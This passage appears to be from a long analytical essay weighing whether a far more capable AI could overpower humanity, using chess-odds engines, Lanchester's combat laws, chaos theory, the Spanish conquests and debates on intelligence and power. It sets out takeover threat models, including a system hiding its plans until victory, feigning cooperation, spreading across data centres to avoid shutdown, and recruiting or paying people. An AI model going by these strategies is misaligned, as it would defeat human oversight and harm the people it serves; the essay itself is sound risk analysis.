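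These games led titotal to conclude that a large enough advantage in resources will defeat any level of intelligence. That is true in chess, and it refutes Miles's claim as a general rule. But the games are a poor guide to how large the advantage must be, because Stockfish picks its moves to work against good replies. A strong human giving odds to a beginner would set traps instead.

### Engines that specialise in odds

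The EA Forum post *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* used chess ratings to estimate how far skill can make up for missing pieces. It put the chess program AlphaZero at about 3500 and a pawn at about 200 rating points. Losing a queen should then lower AlphaZero's rating by about 2,000 points, to about 1500, and a grandmaster rated 2500 "should reliably crush" a player at that level. The post took this as evidence that superintelligence is not omnipotence.

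Programmers have since shown that how much a missing piece weakens a chess program depends heavily on how the program plays. Leela Chess Zero is a free program that, like AlphaZero, learned chess by playing against itself. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how Leela's developers retrained it to play with missing pieces, using games against a program that imitates strong human players. Leela then played 18 games without a knight against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes each plus 10 seconds a move. It won 14, drew 2 and lost 2. An earlier program, Komodo Dragon, had won only 3 of its 21 games against grandmasters, also without a knight, and lost 10.

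Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports a stricter test from November 2025. The players competed for prize money and met in person, which ruled out cheating. They had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved at blitz speed and ran up to 12 games at once on a home computer. Leela played 31 games without one of its rooks against players with an average rating of 2166, winning 18, drawing 8 and losing 5. A player rated 2321 with a full set of pieces would be expected to do as well. This figure may understate Leela's strength, because most of its opponents were aged 12 to 23 and young players are often better than their ratings.

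Leela does even better in fast games. Again playing without a rook, it beat grandmasters from the world's top 50 by 39 wins to 9, with 11 draws, in blitz games mostly played with 3 minutes each plus 2 seconds a move. One of these grandmasters, Hikaru Nakamura, lost 14–2 when Leela played without a knight and 9.5–4.5 when it played without a rook (Kaufman, 2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*). He had expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference.

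Nakamura only drew a match against Leela without its queen in bullet games, which are faster than blitz. By the end of 2025, a player needed to be close to international-master strength to break even with the queenless Leela in blitz. So the EA Forum's calculation was badly wrong about fast chess, but it is probably right about slow chess, where Leela Chess Zero estimates that a player rated about 2400 is an even match for Leela missing only a rook.

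These results also change what we can learn from titotal's experiment. Like Leela, Stockfish is far stronger than any human, but it lost almost every game to titotal when it played without its queen. Leela would probably have won at the same odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* reports that the early 2024 version already performed at about 1800 on the website Lichess's rating scale without its queen in games of moderate length. Titotal was rated 1600 on Lichess in such games.

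### Why playing for mistakes works

Suppose a program is a rook down and can choose between two moves. A quiet move gives it a 5 percent chance of winning. A trap gives it a 40 percent chance if the opponent falls for it and 1 percent if the opponent sees the right reply. A program that assumes perfect replies values the trap at 1 percent and plays the quiet move. If human opponents fall for the trap 30 percent of the time, its actual chance of winning is 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 1, or about 13 percent.

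Ordinary programs have trouble playing this way because the longer they examine a trap, the more clearly they identify the best reply and the more weight they give to the opponent finding it. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) introduced a method that avoids this. The program examines the opponent's possible replies only up to a limit, then fixes the probability it assigns to each and goes on calculating its own moves in depth. However long the program calculates, the opponent it simulates can therefore still make mistakes.

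Joshi compared the two methods by having each play without a queen against the same opponent:

| Positions examined per move | Games won, ordinary search | Games won, Joshi's method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Calculating 25 times as much lowered the share of wins from 35 to 25 percent with the ordinary method, but raised it from 58 to 82 percent with Joshi's method. So extra computing power made up for the missing queen only when the program had a realistic model of its opponent. Joshi's method also added about 150 rating points to Leela's results against people online.

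With best play on both sides, the player with an extra rook wins, so Leela needs human errors to win without its rook. People make fewer errors when they have more time to think, while extra time helps Leela much less because it already calculates well at blitz speed. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that moving from 3-minute to 90-minute games improves people's results against the rookless Leela by about 600 rating points. Even then, people have to play extremely well to win. In Jerusalem, nobody won a game with an accuracy below 97 percent, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost with 90 to 92 percent.

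Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a contest that shows how Leela makes errors more likely. Leela gave up its queen for only a knight, and Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could outscore it over 30 blitz games in a row. International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games with one extra second a move. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, won the prize, scoring 20–14 in total after losing more games than he won on the first day. Leela often blocked the position so that its opponents could not see how to win without giving material back, and they needed more than 70 moves on average to beat it.

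Long games give people more chances to make a serious mistake. If a player has a 1 percent chance of making one on each move, the chance of getting through 70 moves without one is about 49 percent. At 3 percent per move, it is about 12 percent. The calculation is too simple, because a player who is a queen ahead can survive a mistake or two, but it shows why Leela benefits from prolonging a lost game.

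Trading pieces helps the side that has more of them. Not counting the king, a full side is worth 39 points and a side without its queen 30, a lead of 30 percent. If both players lose their bishops and knights, the totals fall to 27 and 18, a lead of 50 percent. Trades also leave fewer pieces for setting traps. Leela therefore avoids equal trades where it can. Kaufman points out that this is good strategy against other programs as well as people, since it is better to be behind 9 to 8 than 5 to 4. The people who beat Leela in Jerusalem won mainly by simplifying the game.

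In a conflict with a machine, this advice would mean slowing things down and keeping them simple. But time helps the side with more material in chess partly because neither player can gain new pieces except by promoting pawns. A machine might gain more from a delay than people would if it could use the time to buy computers, copy itself or build weapons.

### Lanchester's laws

Chess shows how much skill makes up for missing pieces, but it is a poor guide to being outnumbered by separate opponents who can all act at once. In *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916), the engineer Lanchester developed a mathematical theory of that problem to explain why generals try to concentrate their forces. He found that the value of numbers depends on how the two sides fight.

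With guns, every soldier can fire at any enemy within range. If R red soldiers fight G green ones, each side's losses per minute depend on how many enemies are shooting and how effective each of them is:

- Red's losses per minute = g × G
- Green's losses per minute = r × R

Here r and g are the numbers of enemies that one red or one green soldier puts out of action per minute. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that r × R² − g × G² stays the same throughout the battle. If it is positive at the start, red wins, because green runs out of soldiers first. A side's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness per soldier multiplied by the *square* of its numbers, a result known as Lanchester's square law.

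Suppose 1,000 red soldiers fight 100 green ones. In Lanchester's model, an army's strength is the effectiveness of each soldier times the square of the number of soldiers. For an even fight, each green soldier must therefore be 100 times as effective as each red one, although red has only ten times as many soldiers. The number is squared because a larger army both fires more shots and spreads the enemy's shots over more targets. In Lanchester's example, a machine gunner fires as effectively as sixteen riflemen but replaces only four of them in such a battle, because he draws the fire that would have been spread over four men and so lasts a quarter as long on average.

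The linear law applies when a larger force can't use all its soldiers at once. In a battle with swords, each soldier fights roughly one opponent and the rest of the larger force waits behind. Unaimed shelling also follows the linear law, because fewer soldiers in an area mean fewer hits. In these cases r × R − g × G stays constant. A side outnumbered ten to one then needs only a tenfold advantage per soldier.

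*A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) argues that an army can make up for a lack of skill with a small increase in numbers under the square law, but not under the linear law.

The square law also shows why a divided force is weak. Suppose 1,000 blue soldiers fight 1,000 equally effective red soldiers, who are split into two groups of 500 and fight one group at a time. After the first battle, blue has √(1,000² − 500²), or about 866, soldiers left. After the second, it has √(866² − 500²), or about 707. Blue has destroyed an army of its own size and lost only about 293 soldiers. The divided red army was only as strong as a single force of about 707. Under the linear law, dividing the red army would have made no difference.

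*Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) gives an example in which dividing the larger army reverses the result. Red has twice as many soldiers as green, but each green soldier is three times as effective. Red wins a single battle because its strength is 2² = 4 and green's is 3. If green can fight the two halves of red one after the other, green wins with 58 percent of its soldiers left. More generally, splitting an army into N equal groups that fight in turn divides its strength by N. If the larger army fought in ten equal groups, one after another, a side outnumbered ten to one could win with a little more than a tenfold advantage per soldier, instead of a hundredfold one.

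This matters for the adding argument because humanity's nearly 200 countries have no common command, and their numbers would count in full only if they acted together. Under Lanchester's laws, a smaller side can therefore gain from skill by making each unit more effective, dividing its enemies, or choosing conditions in which the linear law applies.

### How well the laws fit real battles

MacKay reports that neither law fits detailed records of large battles well, including those of the German–Soviet tank battle of Kursk in 1943. He thinks this is to be expected, because the square law describes two armies shooting at each other continuously, and accurate records are very hard to keep during such fighting. Good records are more likely to describe a series of smaller engagements.

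Researchers have therefore tried raising the numbers to whatever power fits best instead of squaring them. An exponent of 2 gives the square law and an exponent of 1 the linear law. One analysis of a range of battles, by the military analyst D. S. Hartley, implies an exponent of 0.7, which would make skill matter more than numbers. The table shows how large an advantage each unit on the smaller side would need for an even fight. The second case compares eight billion people with 300 million copies of an AI system, a ratio of about 27 to 1. That number of copies is possible under Karnofsky's assumptions.

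| Rule | Outnumbered 10 to 1 | Outnumbered 27 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Square law (exponent 2) | 100 times | 729 times |
| Linear law (exponent 1) | 10 times | 27 times |
| Hartley's fit (exponent 0.7) | 5 times | 10 times |

These figures are not estimates for a real conflict, because neither copies of a program nor most people are soldiers, and being ten times better at planning need not make anyone ten times as destructive. But the answer for the same two forces ranges from 10 to 729, so we can learn very little from the ratio of people to machines until we know how they would fight. MacKay also considers this kind of model of little use for predicting any particular battle, because the best exponent varies so much between battles.

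Other evidence suggests that the square law often exaggerates the value of numbers. Lanchester had air combat in mind, but Horwood, MacKay and Price found that data from several air campaigns do not follow the square law. They found a difference between attackers and defenders instead. Larger groups of animals usually win conflicts with smaller ones, according to *Coordination costs may counteract the positive effects of a larger group size*, but vervet monkeys are an exception. Their larger groups spread out more, and groups that are more spread out win less often.

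Two variations on Lanchester's equations fit a small, capable force better than either of his own laws. In the first, from MacKay, a few highly effective units face a very large number of weak ones. The large side cannot use all its units at once, while the small side always has a target close by. The early part of the battle is then closer to the linear law, even though both sides aim their fire. The small side may still lose later, once its losses mount. The second is the ambush model, which *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019) credits to Deitchman. In this model, a hidden force aims at its enemies, who can only fire into the area where they think it is.

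An AI system spread across thousands of data centres might be in a similar position to the hidden force, because people could see its effects without knowing which computers to shut down. A system confined to one known building would not have this protection.

### What chess leaves out

The chess results understate what skill could do in a real conflict. In chess, both players see the whole board, so neither can hide a piece. The rules are fixed, so nobody can invent a new weapon. Pieces do not change sides, whereas people can be bribed, persuaded or deceived into helping an enemy. The players take turns, so a program that thinks a thousand times faster than its opponent still makes only one move per turn. titotal accepts that secrets, betrayal and new technology favour the more intelligent side.

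A chess player who gives odds has to start the game at a disadvantage, whereas a machine could choose when to begin a conflict. If it expected to lose an open conflict, it could cooperate until its position improved, although people might detect its plans while it was still weak. One of titotal's readers argues that a superintelligence would not reveal that there was a fight until it had secured victory. This would require the machine to keep its plans secret.

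Hoel's StarCraft example has a related weakness, since he gives no results from actual games to show that a 30-second head start would be enough. Another of titotal's readers points out that strategy games often give the computer player many extra resources at higher difficulties, and that humans still reliably beat it. This shows that a large enough advantage in skill can outweigh an advantage in resources in a complex game. However, those computer players are weak, so it doesn't prove that a superintelligence could overcome humanity's resources.

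Chess also makes skill look more powerful than it would be elsewhere, because a program knows exactly what position each move will produce and can play millions of practice games in a short time. Outside chess, much of what a planner needs to know can only come from experiments, and many of those are slow. In the EA Forum post's example, a superintelligence asked to invent a fusion power plant would run imperfect simulations, choose experiments and improve its designs step by step, as human engineers do, though more efficiently. It would also need energy and equipment, and titotal argues that a missile attack on its servers would be somewhat hard to counter with intelligence alone.

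Hoel makes the stronger claim that a machine could hardly conquer the world if it couldn't even predict next week's weather. Better prediction would help, but as one of his readers replies, a plan that works in any weather needs no forecast, and people can often control systems they can't predict. For example, a farmer can protect crops with a greenhouse without forecasting the weather.

Games also allow more practice than a conflict with humanity would. Leela's developers trained it on games against an imitation of its opponents, and by December 2025 people had played more than a million games against its odds versions. A machine could rehearse parts of a plan against humanity, such as breaking into copies of real computer systems, but not the whole conflict against the real opponent. People would lack practice too, because they could not lose first and try again, as Xiong and the players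 who beat OpenAI Five did.

Finally, the people who played Leela had no help. Windows on Theory objects to comparisons with chess, arguing that humans in a real conflict would use all the tools they had. A player who was a rook ahead and could consult Stockfish would make few of the mistakes that Leela relies on, and would almost certainly win. Similarly, titotal suggests that people working with a less intelligent AI system they could control might defeat a much more intelligent one if they also had far more resources. The weaker system would have to stay on their side and be good enough to spot the stronger one's traps.

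Hoel is right that some positions are hopeless however well a machine plays, and a lone program with no money, allies or access to equipment might well be in one. But the Leela results suggest that intuition is a poor guide to which positions are hopeless. For decades, a master could obviously beat a computer that started without a rook. Better programs have made that doubtful, even though the rules of chess are the same. A machine also need not begin with one drone on a map full of human bases, because its starting position would depend on what its developers and customers had already connected it to.

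## Whether greater intelligence becomes power

The adding argument's fourth premise is that the side with more intelligence wins a conflict. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (Patel, 2026) describes a conversation that casts doubt on this premise. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who often covers AI, had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person replied that, by this definition, Donald Trump must be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, and Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived.

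If intelligence is defined more narrowly, as skill at abstract reasoning, the most powerful people do not have the most of it. Patel suspects that extreme power correlates even less with abstract reasoning than with height, though he gives no figures. Premise 4 is therefore trivially true if intelligence just means power, but may be false if it means something else.

The first half of this dilemma confuses ability with position. A chess player who starts a queen ahead wins more games without playing any better, and a president similarly has the advantage of an army and a treasury. To compare Stalin's ability with a physicist's, we would have to start both from the same position in many different settings and see how each did. In Legg and Hutter's formula, every agent starts each environment from the same point, so we can keep the broad definition without ranking Stalin first. The second half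 is more serious, because developers train AI systems largely on work such as coding, and few people have gained power through skill at coding.

### Authority and cooperation

Patel thinks that power comes mainly from getting many people to cooperate, and that people cooperate with those whose authority they accept. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the US government as legitimate, not because he can outthink everyone else.

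On this view, intelligence does more for groups than for individuals. Patel cites the economist Garett Jones, who writes that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with income, while a country's average IQ is strongly correlated with how well the country does. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him and built a global empire. The national correlation is weak evidence that intelligence makes countries successful, because better schools and healthier children in rich countries also raise test scores. Patel concludes that humanity will probably be outcompeted by automated companies in ordinary markets rather than outthought by a single AI.

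That conclusion is not very reassuring, because if automated companies outcompeted all the others, AI systems would run much of the world's production without having fought anyone. One of Patel's readers adds that people have to combine their talents because a brilliant physicist may understand nothing about politics. An AI system with the right training could in principle understand both, and thousands of copies of it could pursue the same goal.

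Copies of an AI system can cooperate without anyone's approval, but they have authority over people only if people give it to them. A board can let the system sign contracts, a ministry can let it decide who gets a permit, or an official can simply follow its advice. People could reverse most of these steps at first, but doing so would become harder once people had forgotten how to do the work themselves.

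### The case that intelligence converts into power

Bostrom listed six "cognitive superpowers" that would help a machine turn intelligence into power: improving AI systems, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and producing economic value. Each can help a machine acquire the others. Money buys computers and pays people, new technology earns money, and a system that is good at improving AI can make itself better at the other five. So a machine might need only one of the six to begin with.

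Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes that AI could be dangerous without superhuman abilities. He asks readers to imagine a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about them, and so about an equally large population of AI systems with similar abilities. The comparison is a good answer to people who think a system without a body must be harmless, but it assumes that we would keep the internet connection open and continue doing business over it.

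In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman reply to Bostrom's list item by item. They argue that hacking, invention and economic production are jobs for engineers, scientists and middle managers, and that excelling at them does not make anyone the leader of a company or country. They also say self-improvement may stall for lack of computing power if progress comes mostly from larger models rather than better algorithms. They are sceptical that greater intelligence makes manipulation much easier, since it helps a person little in getting a bone from a dog or a toy from a child.

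Their point about engineers applies only when engineers hand over their inventions. Someone who designs a weapon for a government gains little power because the government keeps the weapon. A system that kept control of its inventions could gain power without anyone appointing it leader.

### Leaders and long-term plans

Barak and Edelman expect AI to be more useful for work that people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software, than for long-term strategy. Nobody can confidently assess a company's ten-year plan until the company has carried it out. The further ahead a plan reaches, the less predictable its results are, and the less an advantage in processing information helps. If so, a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers could compete with one run entirely by AI.

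As evidence, they use the scores of Swedish men on tests that the army gave to recruits.

| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 |
| Mayors | 0.6 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 |
| Economists | 1.0 |
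| Doctors | 1.2 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if the ability to process information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent, about three standard deviations above the mean, but leaders score lower than doctors.

However, leaders could have fairly ordinary scores even if reasoning mattered as much as anything else. Suppose that political ability depends equally on ten unrelated traits, one of which is reasoning. Each trait then has a correlation of 1/√10, or about 0.32, with political ability. People five standard deviations above average in political ability, about one in 3.5 million, would on average be only 0.32 × 5 = 1.6 standard deviations above the mean in reasoning. Giving an average person ten extra standard deviations of reasoning, and nothing else, would raise their political ability by 3.2 standard deviations. That would put them in about the top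 one in 1,300, which is a large gain but would not make them unbeatable. A machine that improved at several of the ten traits would gain more.

The Swedish scores also rise steadily with the size of the company, which suggests that intelligence has some value in running one. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) offers another possible explanation for the scores, that intelligent people on average lack some other quality executives need, such as charisma. It also distinguishes the skill needed for good long-term planning, which can still be high, from the benefit of additional intelligence, which shrinks. On this reading, Barak and Edelman have shown that a machine's advantage may be smaller than people expect, but not that it is close to zero.

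Two of their readers object to the division between short-term and long-term work. One says it isn't enough to show that most long-term strategies fail, because a machine needs only one that people cannot match. The other points out that science depends on long research programmes. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof. Many politicians and executives, by contrast, look no further than the next election or quarter.

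Barak and Edelman also doubted in 2022 that developers could train a machine to plan far ahead by trial and error. If each step carries a 10 percent chance of an irreversible mistake, only about 0.5 percent (0.9^50) of 50-step attempts reach the end, so the system has few successes to learn from. Progress has continued so far despite this difficulty, and by 2026 models were completing half of the software tasks that take a skilled person about 12 hours. Nobody has shown a similar result for plans that take years and depend on how other people respond.

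### Persuasion and human limits

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish AI's capability from its power. They expect capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely, but argue that people can stop very capable systems from acquiring much power. They also see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. They think few real tasks are like chess, where speed gives machines a decisive advantage and a human partner can hardly do better than accept the computer's moves.

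They predict that AI will not clearly outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think people already do both about as well as the tasks allow.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right to look closely at what persuasion experiments measure. In one study, researchers asked only whether people believed a claim after talking to a model, or whether they would give a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would do anyway. Neither result shows whether a model could talk someone into sabotaging a power station. Such persuasion is also hard to test, because no ethical experiment can ask people to seriously harm themselves or others.

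But a system seeking power would seldom need people to act against their interests. It could pay them, help them win elections or give them an advantage over a rival. An employee who follows a profitable instruction may not know that it serves some other purpose.

Narayanan and Kapoor's other main argument is that new technology takes time to spread. Electricity, computers and the internet took decades to change the economy because organisations had to work out how to use them. This is good evidence about how soon AI will transform ordinary businesses, but weaker evidence about a deliberate attempt to gain power, for which a system would need access to only a few important organisations.

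### Chaos and prediction

Some limits on prediction apply to any mind. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) base their argument on chaos theory, the study of systems in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather is the classic example. Computer simulations are useful for several days, but Heninger and Johnson write that after about ten days, historical averages for the place and season give better forecasts.

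Heninger (2023) works through the simpler case of a ball bouncing between the disks of a pinball machine. Each bounce multiplies the uncertainty about its position by about 5. Suppose we know where the ball is to within the width of an atom, about 10^−10 metres. After 12 bounces the uncertainty is:

5^12 × 10^−10 ≈ 0.024 metres

That is 2.4 centimetres, about the size of a disk, so we can no longer tell which disk the ball will hit. If we could measure the starting position only to a tenth of a millimetre, we would lose track of the ball after three or four bounces. Measuring it a million times more precisely therefore lets us predict fewer than nine extra bounces. Greater intelligence cannot get round this, because the missing information is the ball's exact starting position, not how to calculate its path.

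AI Impacts uses this to dismiss one kind of story about superintelligence, in which a machine says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice and so starts a long chain of events that ends in catastrophe, because no mind could plan such a chain. People may be partly unpredictable for the same reason. Networks of neurons can behave chaotically, with errors growing in less than a second, so even a perfect simulation of someone's brain might soon stop matching the original. If so, a machine could not find an argument that was certain to work by testing a thousand of them on a simulated person.

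A superintelligent system could still make statistical predictions, as advertisers do. If a message persuades one person in a thousand, sending it to a million people would persuade about a thousand, and the sender does not need to know in advance which ones.

### Steering without a forecast

The pinball example has a larger gap, because players who cannot predict 12 bounces can still control the game so that they don't need to. Heninger notes that professionals catch the ball on the flippers, aim for ramps that return it to them, and avoid the parts of the table where its path is chaotic. In the comments on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, the essayist Gwern replies that good players can keep a ball in play for days, until they are too tired to continue.

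Control is much easier than prediction because errors can be corrected before they compound. An error of 1 that grows fivefold at each step reaches about 244 million after 12 steps, but it never exceeds 5 if someone measures it after every step and reduces it to 1 again. Gwern describes speed, accurate prediction and powerful intervention as substitutes for one another. The controls in an experimental fusion reactor, for example, are fairly simple, but they respond fast enough to hold a chaotic plasma in place. In economics, *Prediction* (Millner and Heyen, 2021) similarly shows that short-range forecasts can partly replace long-range ones when people can adjust their decisions as they go.

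*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* adds that if unpredictable systems made it impossible to carry out ambitious plans, humans could not have carried out theirs. To show that machines can do no better than people, someone would have to show that people have already found nearly all the useful regularities in the world.

These replies refute the claim that chaos would keep a superintelligence near the human level. But just as a pinball player needs to see the ball and have flippers, a machine trying to steer a government would need current information about it and some means of influencing it. It would also have to keep intervening, and if the plan were secret, each correction would give someone another chance to notice. Barak and Edelman's argument is therefore stronger for a plan that has to run for years without adjustment than for one that a machine can revise every day.

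### Humans and chimpanzees

The usual evidence that intelligence brings power is that humans control the fate of chimpanzees. In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that more intelligence may not always bring more power, because abilities can run into bottlenecks. They still expect a gap to open between machines and humans like the one between humans and chimpanzees. Whether the comparison supports them depends on how humans gained their advantage.

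The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that human success comes mainly from culture, the knowledge that each generation learns from the last and adds to, rather than from the abilities of individuals. When researchers gave the same tests to two-year-old children, chimpanzees and orangutans, the children did about as well as the chimpanzees at problems involving space, quantity and cause, but were far better at learning from others. In 1861 Burke and Wills starved in the Australian interior, where local people had lived for thousands of years. The explorers ate a local plant but did not know how to prepare it safely, and they could not work that out in time.

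Barak and Edelman similarly argue that Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he was born later and had more earlier work to build on, not because he was smarter. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that technology, not biology, made humans powerful, since our distant ancestors had nearly the same brains as modern people but far less control over their surroundings.

But comparing ourselves with our ancestors cannot show what happens when brains improve, because their brains were nearly the same as ours. Chimpanzees can't simply acquire our culture. In the 1930s two psychologists raised a chimpanzee called Gua alongside their baby son, and she never learned to speak. So a brain that can absorb and extend culture is necessary for human power, but not sufficient. Individual ability and accumulated knowledge depend on each other, and we cannot separate how much each contributes.

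A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same structure. If this difference between individual brains is the main reason humans have control over chimpanzees, the precedent is alarming, because a further improvement in intelligence might give a superintelligent system similar control over humans.

If culture explains most of humanity's power over other animals, one brilliant machine is less alarming, because it would start with roughly the knowledge people already have. How quickly machines share what they learn would then matter more. A child takes about twenty years to absorb a small part of human knowledge, whereas developers can give a million copies of a model the same new skill at once. That could give machines a cultural advantage over people like the one people have over other animals, even if each copy were no cleverer than a person. But much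 practical knowledge has never been written down, so machines would still have to learn it from people or by experience.

Human intelligence also took a long time to turn into power. Our species is about 300,000 years old but has farmed for only about the last 12,000, so for most of their history humans had nothing like their present power. A machine could gain power faster because it would start with the knowledge and technology humans have already developed.

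### Small Spanish forces in Mexico and Peru

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 600 foot soldiers and 16 horsemen, according to the University of Warwick's *The Conquest of the Mainland*. About 1.5 million people lived in the Valley of Mexico, the centre of the Aztec empire. Two years later Cortés had taken the empire's capital, Tenochtitlan. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro, with 168 men, captured Atahualpa, the ruler of the Inca empire in Peru.

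In his 2020 talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo uses these cases to criticise the idea that a machine would need to be stronger than the rest of the world combined to take over. The Spaniards had better weapons, but he denies that their advantage was "god-like". Their guns were slow to reload, and many Spaniards swapped their steel armour for Aztec cloth armour. He describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which a small force wins a battle, gains allies, and uses them to win the next one. He thinks a machine could take over in the same way without any revolutionary weapon.

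Local allies made up most of Cortés's army, 98 percent of it by Kokotajlo's estimate. The Aztecs demanded tribute and captives for sacrifice from their neighbours, many of whom, especially the Tlaxcalans, joined Cortés. At the final siege of Tenochtitlan, about 1,000 Spaniards and 50,000 to 200,000 local allies fought perhaps 80,000 defending warriors, so the attackers may well have outnumbered the defenders.

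The historian Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, rejects the story that a few Spaniards quickly brought down great empires. Publishers Weekly's review of the book summarises the conquest as "in many respects a civil war between natives". The claim that the Spaniards won because people took them for gods is also false. The historian Camilla Townsend points out in *Burying the White Gods* (2003) that one of the first writers to make that claim in print, in 1552, was Cortés's former chaplain, who had never been to the Americas.

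Disease also did much of the damage. Late in 1520, after the Aztecs had driven the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan and killed about half of them, smallpox swept the city and killed the new Aztec ruler. It reached Peru before Pizarro did and killed the Inca ruler and his heir, and two of the ruler's other sons then fought a civil war. According to Macmillan's textbook *Making Historical Arguments*, European diseases were at least as important as military technology in Cortés's victory. But smallpox struck the Spaniards' allies too, and the Aztecs kept fighting through it, according to the University of Warwick lecture. Kokotajlo's third case, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, supports his reading better on this point, because Afonso seized ports around the Indian Ocean from people who had long been exposed to the same diseases as Europeans.

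Historians have not agreed on how much each cause contributed. The evidence supports the view that a small group with useful skills joined a large coalition, and that the group's successors ended up ruling both the enemy and most of the allies. This is almost as worrying as the idea that cleverness lets a few hundred people defeat millions, which the evidence does not support. The Tlaxcalans acted in their interests as they saw them in 1519. They wanted to defeat an old enemy and could not foresee Spanish rule.

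For the same reason, a machine would not need to outfight eight billion people if some of them were willing to use it against others. But it would lack some of the Spaniards' advantages. They had a kingdom that could send more men, and the people they met knew almost nothing about Spain's earlier conquests, whereas people today can read about Cortés. The choice of cases also makes conquest look easier than it was, since Kokotajlo says that perhaps half a dozen to a dozen other expeditions wandered around the Americas and starved.

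The organisation of the two empires also matters. Both depended heavily on one ruler, and the Spaniards took over existing systems of tribute. Smaller and less organised peoples resisted for much longer. Humanity has no single ruler whom a superintelligent system could capture, but the system could exploit divisions between people.

### Cats and emus

In *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk published on Idle Words, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski collected cases in which humans failed to get their way with less intelligent animals. If Stephen Hawking's cat did not want to get into its carrier, Hawking could do nothing about it, however well he understood cats. Einstein could have tried force, but his intelligence would not have helped him then, and the cat could have scratched him. In the 1930s, Australian soldiers with machine guns tried to kill large numbers of emus that were damaging crops,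 but the birds scattered and the soldiers gave up.

Persuasion cannot work on an animal that doesn't understand what you say, so the example of Hawking's cat is fair on that point. Most owners still get their cats to the vet, using food, a towel or a closed door. Humans do understand language, and AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so we are much easier to persuade than cats. Hawking could also have asked someone else to lift the cat, and a machine without a body could likewise ask or pay people to act for it.

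The emus defeated only an army officer and two soldiers with two machine guns. In 1934 the authorities instead paid farmers a bounty for each bird killed, and farmers claimed more than 57,000 bounties in six months. This method was cheap, gave many people a reason to kill emus, and worked much better than the direct attack. The soldiers' failure shows that greater intelligence does not guarantee success at the first attempt, especially when people put little effort into it. It does not show that emus could have stopped a determined effort, and they never came close to taking control of Australia.

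### Time, experiments and cooperation

How quickly a machine could gain power depends on what each ability needs besides thinking.

| Ability | What it needs besides thinking | Likely source of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and programming | Computing power and a way to check answers | Little, where software can do the checking |
| Hacking | Access to the target and computers to work from | Defences that the machine cannot study beforehand |
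| Inventing physical technology | Experiments, materials and factories | Tests that take a fixed time |
| Earning money | Customers, accounts and legal standing | Contracts, regulation and trust |
| Persuasion | Contact with people | Building a reputation and learning from replies |
| Strategy | Current information and the ability to act on it | Other people's decisions |

People can design an mRNA vaccine in two days, but testing, making and approving it may take a year or more, according to a commenter on *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*. The first covid vaccines took about eleven months, so designing them instantly would have saved less than 1 percent of that time. A more intelligent designer might choose better experiments and need fewer of them, but would still have to wait for volunteers' immune systems to respond.

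The most impressive AI results of 2026 were the computer-checked proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem. They belong in the table's first row because they required neither laboratory work nor anyone's consent. They are strong evidence that machines can rapidly speed up work in which thinking is the bottleneck, but much weaker evidence about work that depends on physical tests.

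Evidence about earning money and working in organisations is more mixed. In tests, the best models do about as well as skilled generalists at some paid work. But agents have trouble working together without a leader, which is a serious weakness for any system trying to take power, though developers have a strong commercial reason to fix it.

Human cooperation may be the easiest requirement for a system to meet while it appears useful. Companies connect AI agents to their code, accounts and customers because they expect to profit. In the proof projects, people supplied the computers and set the goal. A system that openly worked against its owners would lose that help and have to find other computers or other people to support it.

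## How a far more capable system could be resisted

A system that openly worked against people would lose much of their help, but that alone would not stop it. People would have to notice the threat, agree on a response, have the means to stop the system, and use them while they still worked. If people failed at any one of these, they would lose, however many of them there were.

Time limits all four. Suppose people need N days to notice a hostile system, A days to agree on what to do and U days to do it. They succeed only if

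N + A + U < W

where W is the number of days until their means of stopping the system no longer work. W may be long for a program that runs in one building and very short for one that already runs all over the world.

### Noticing the threat

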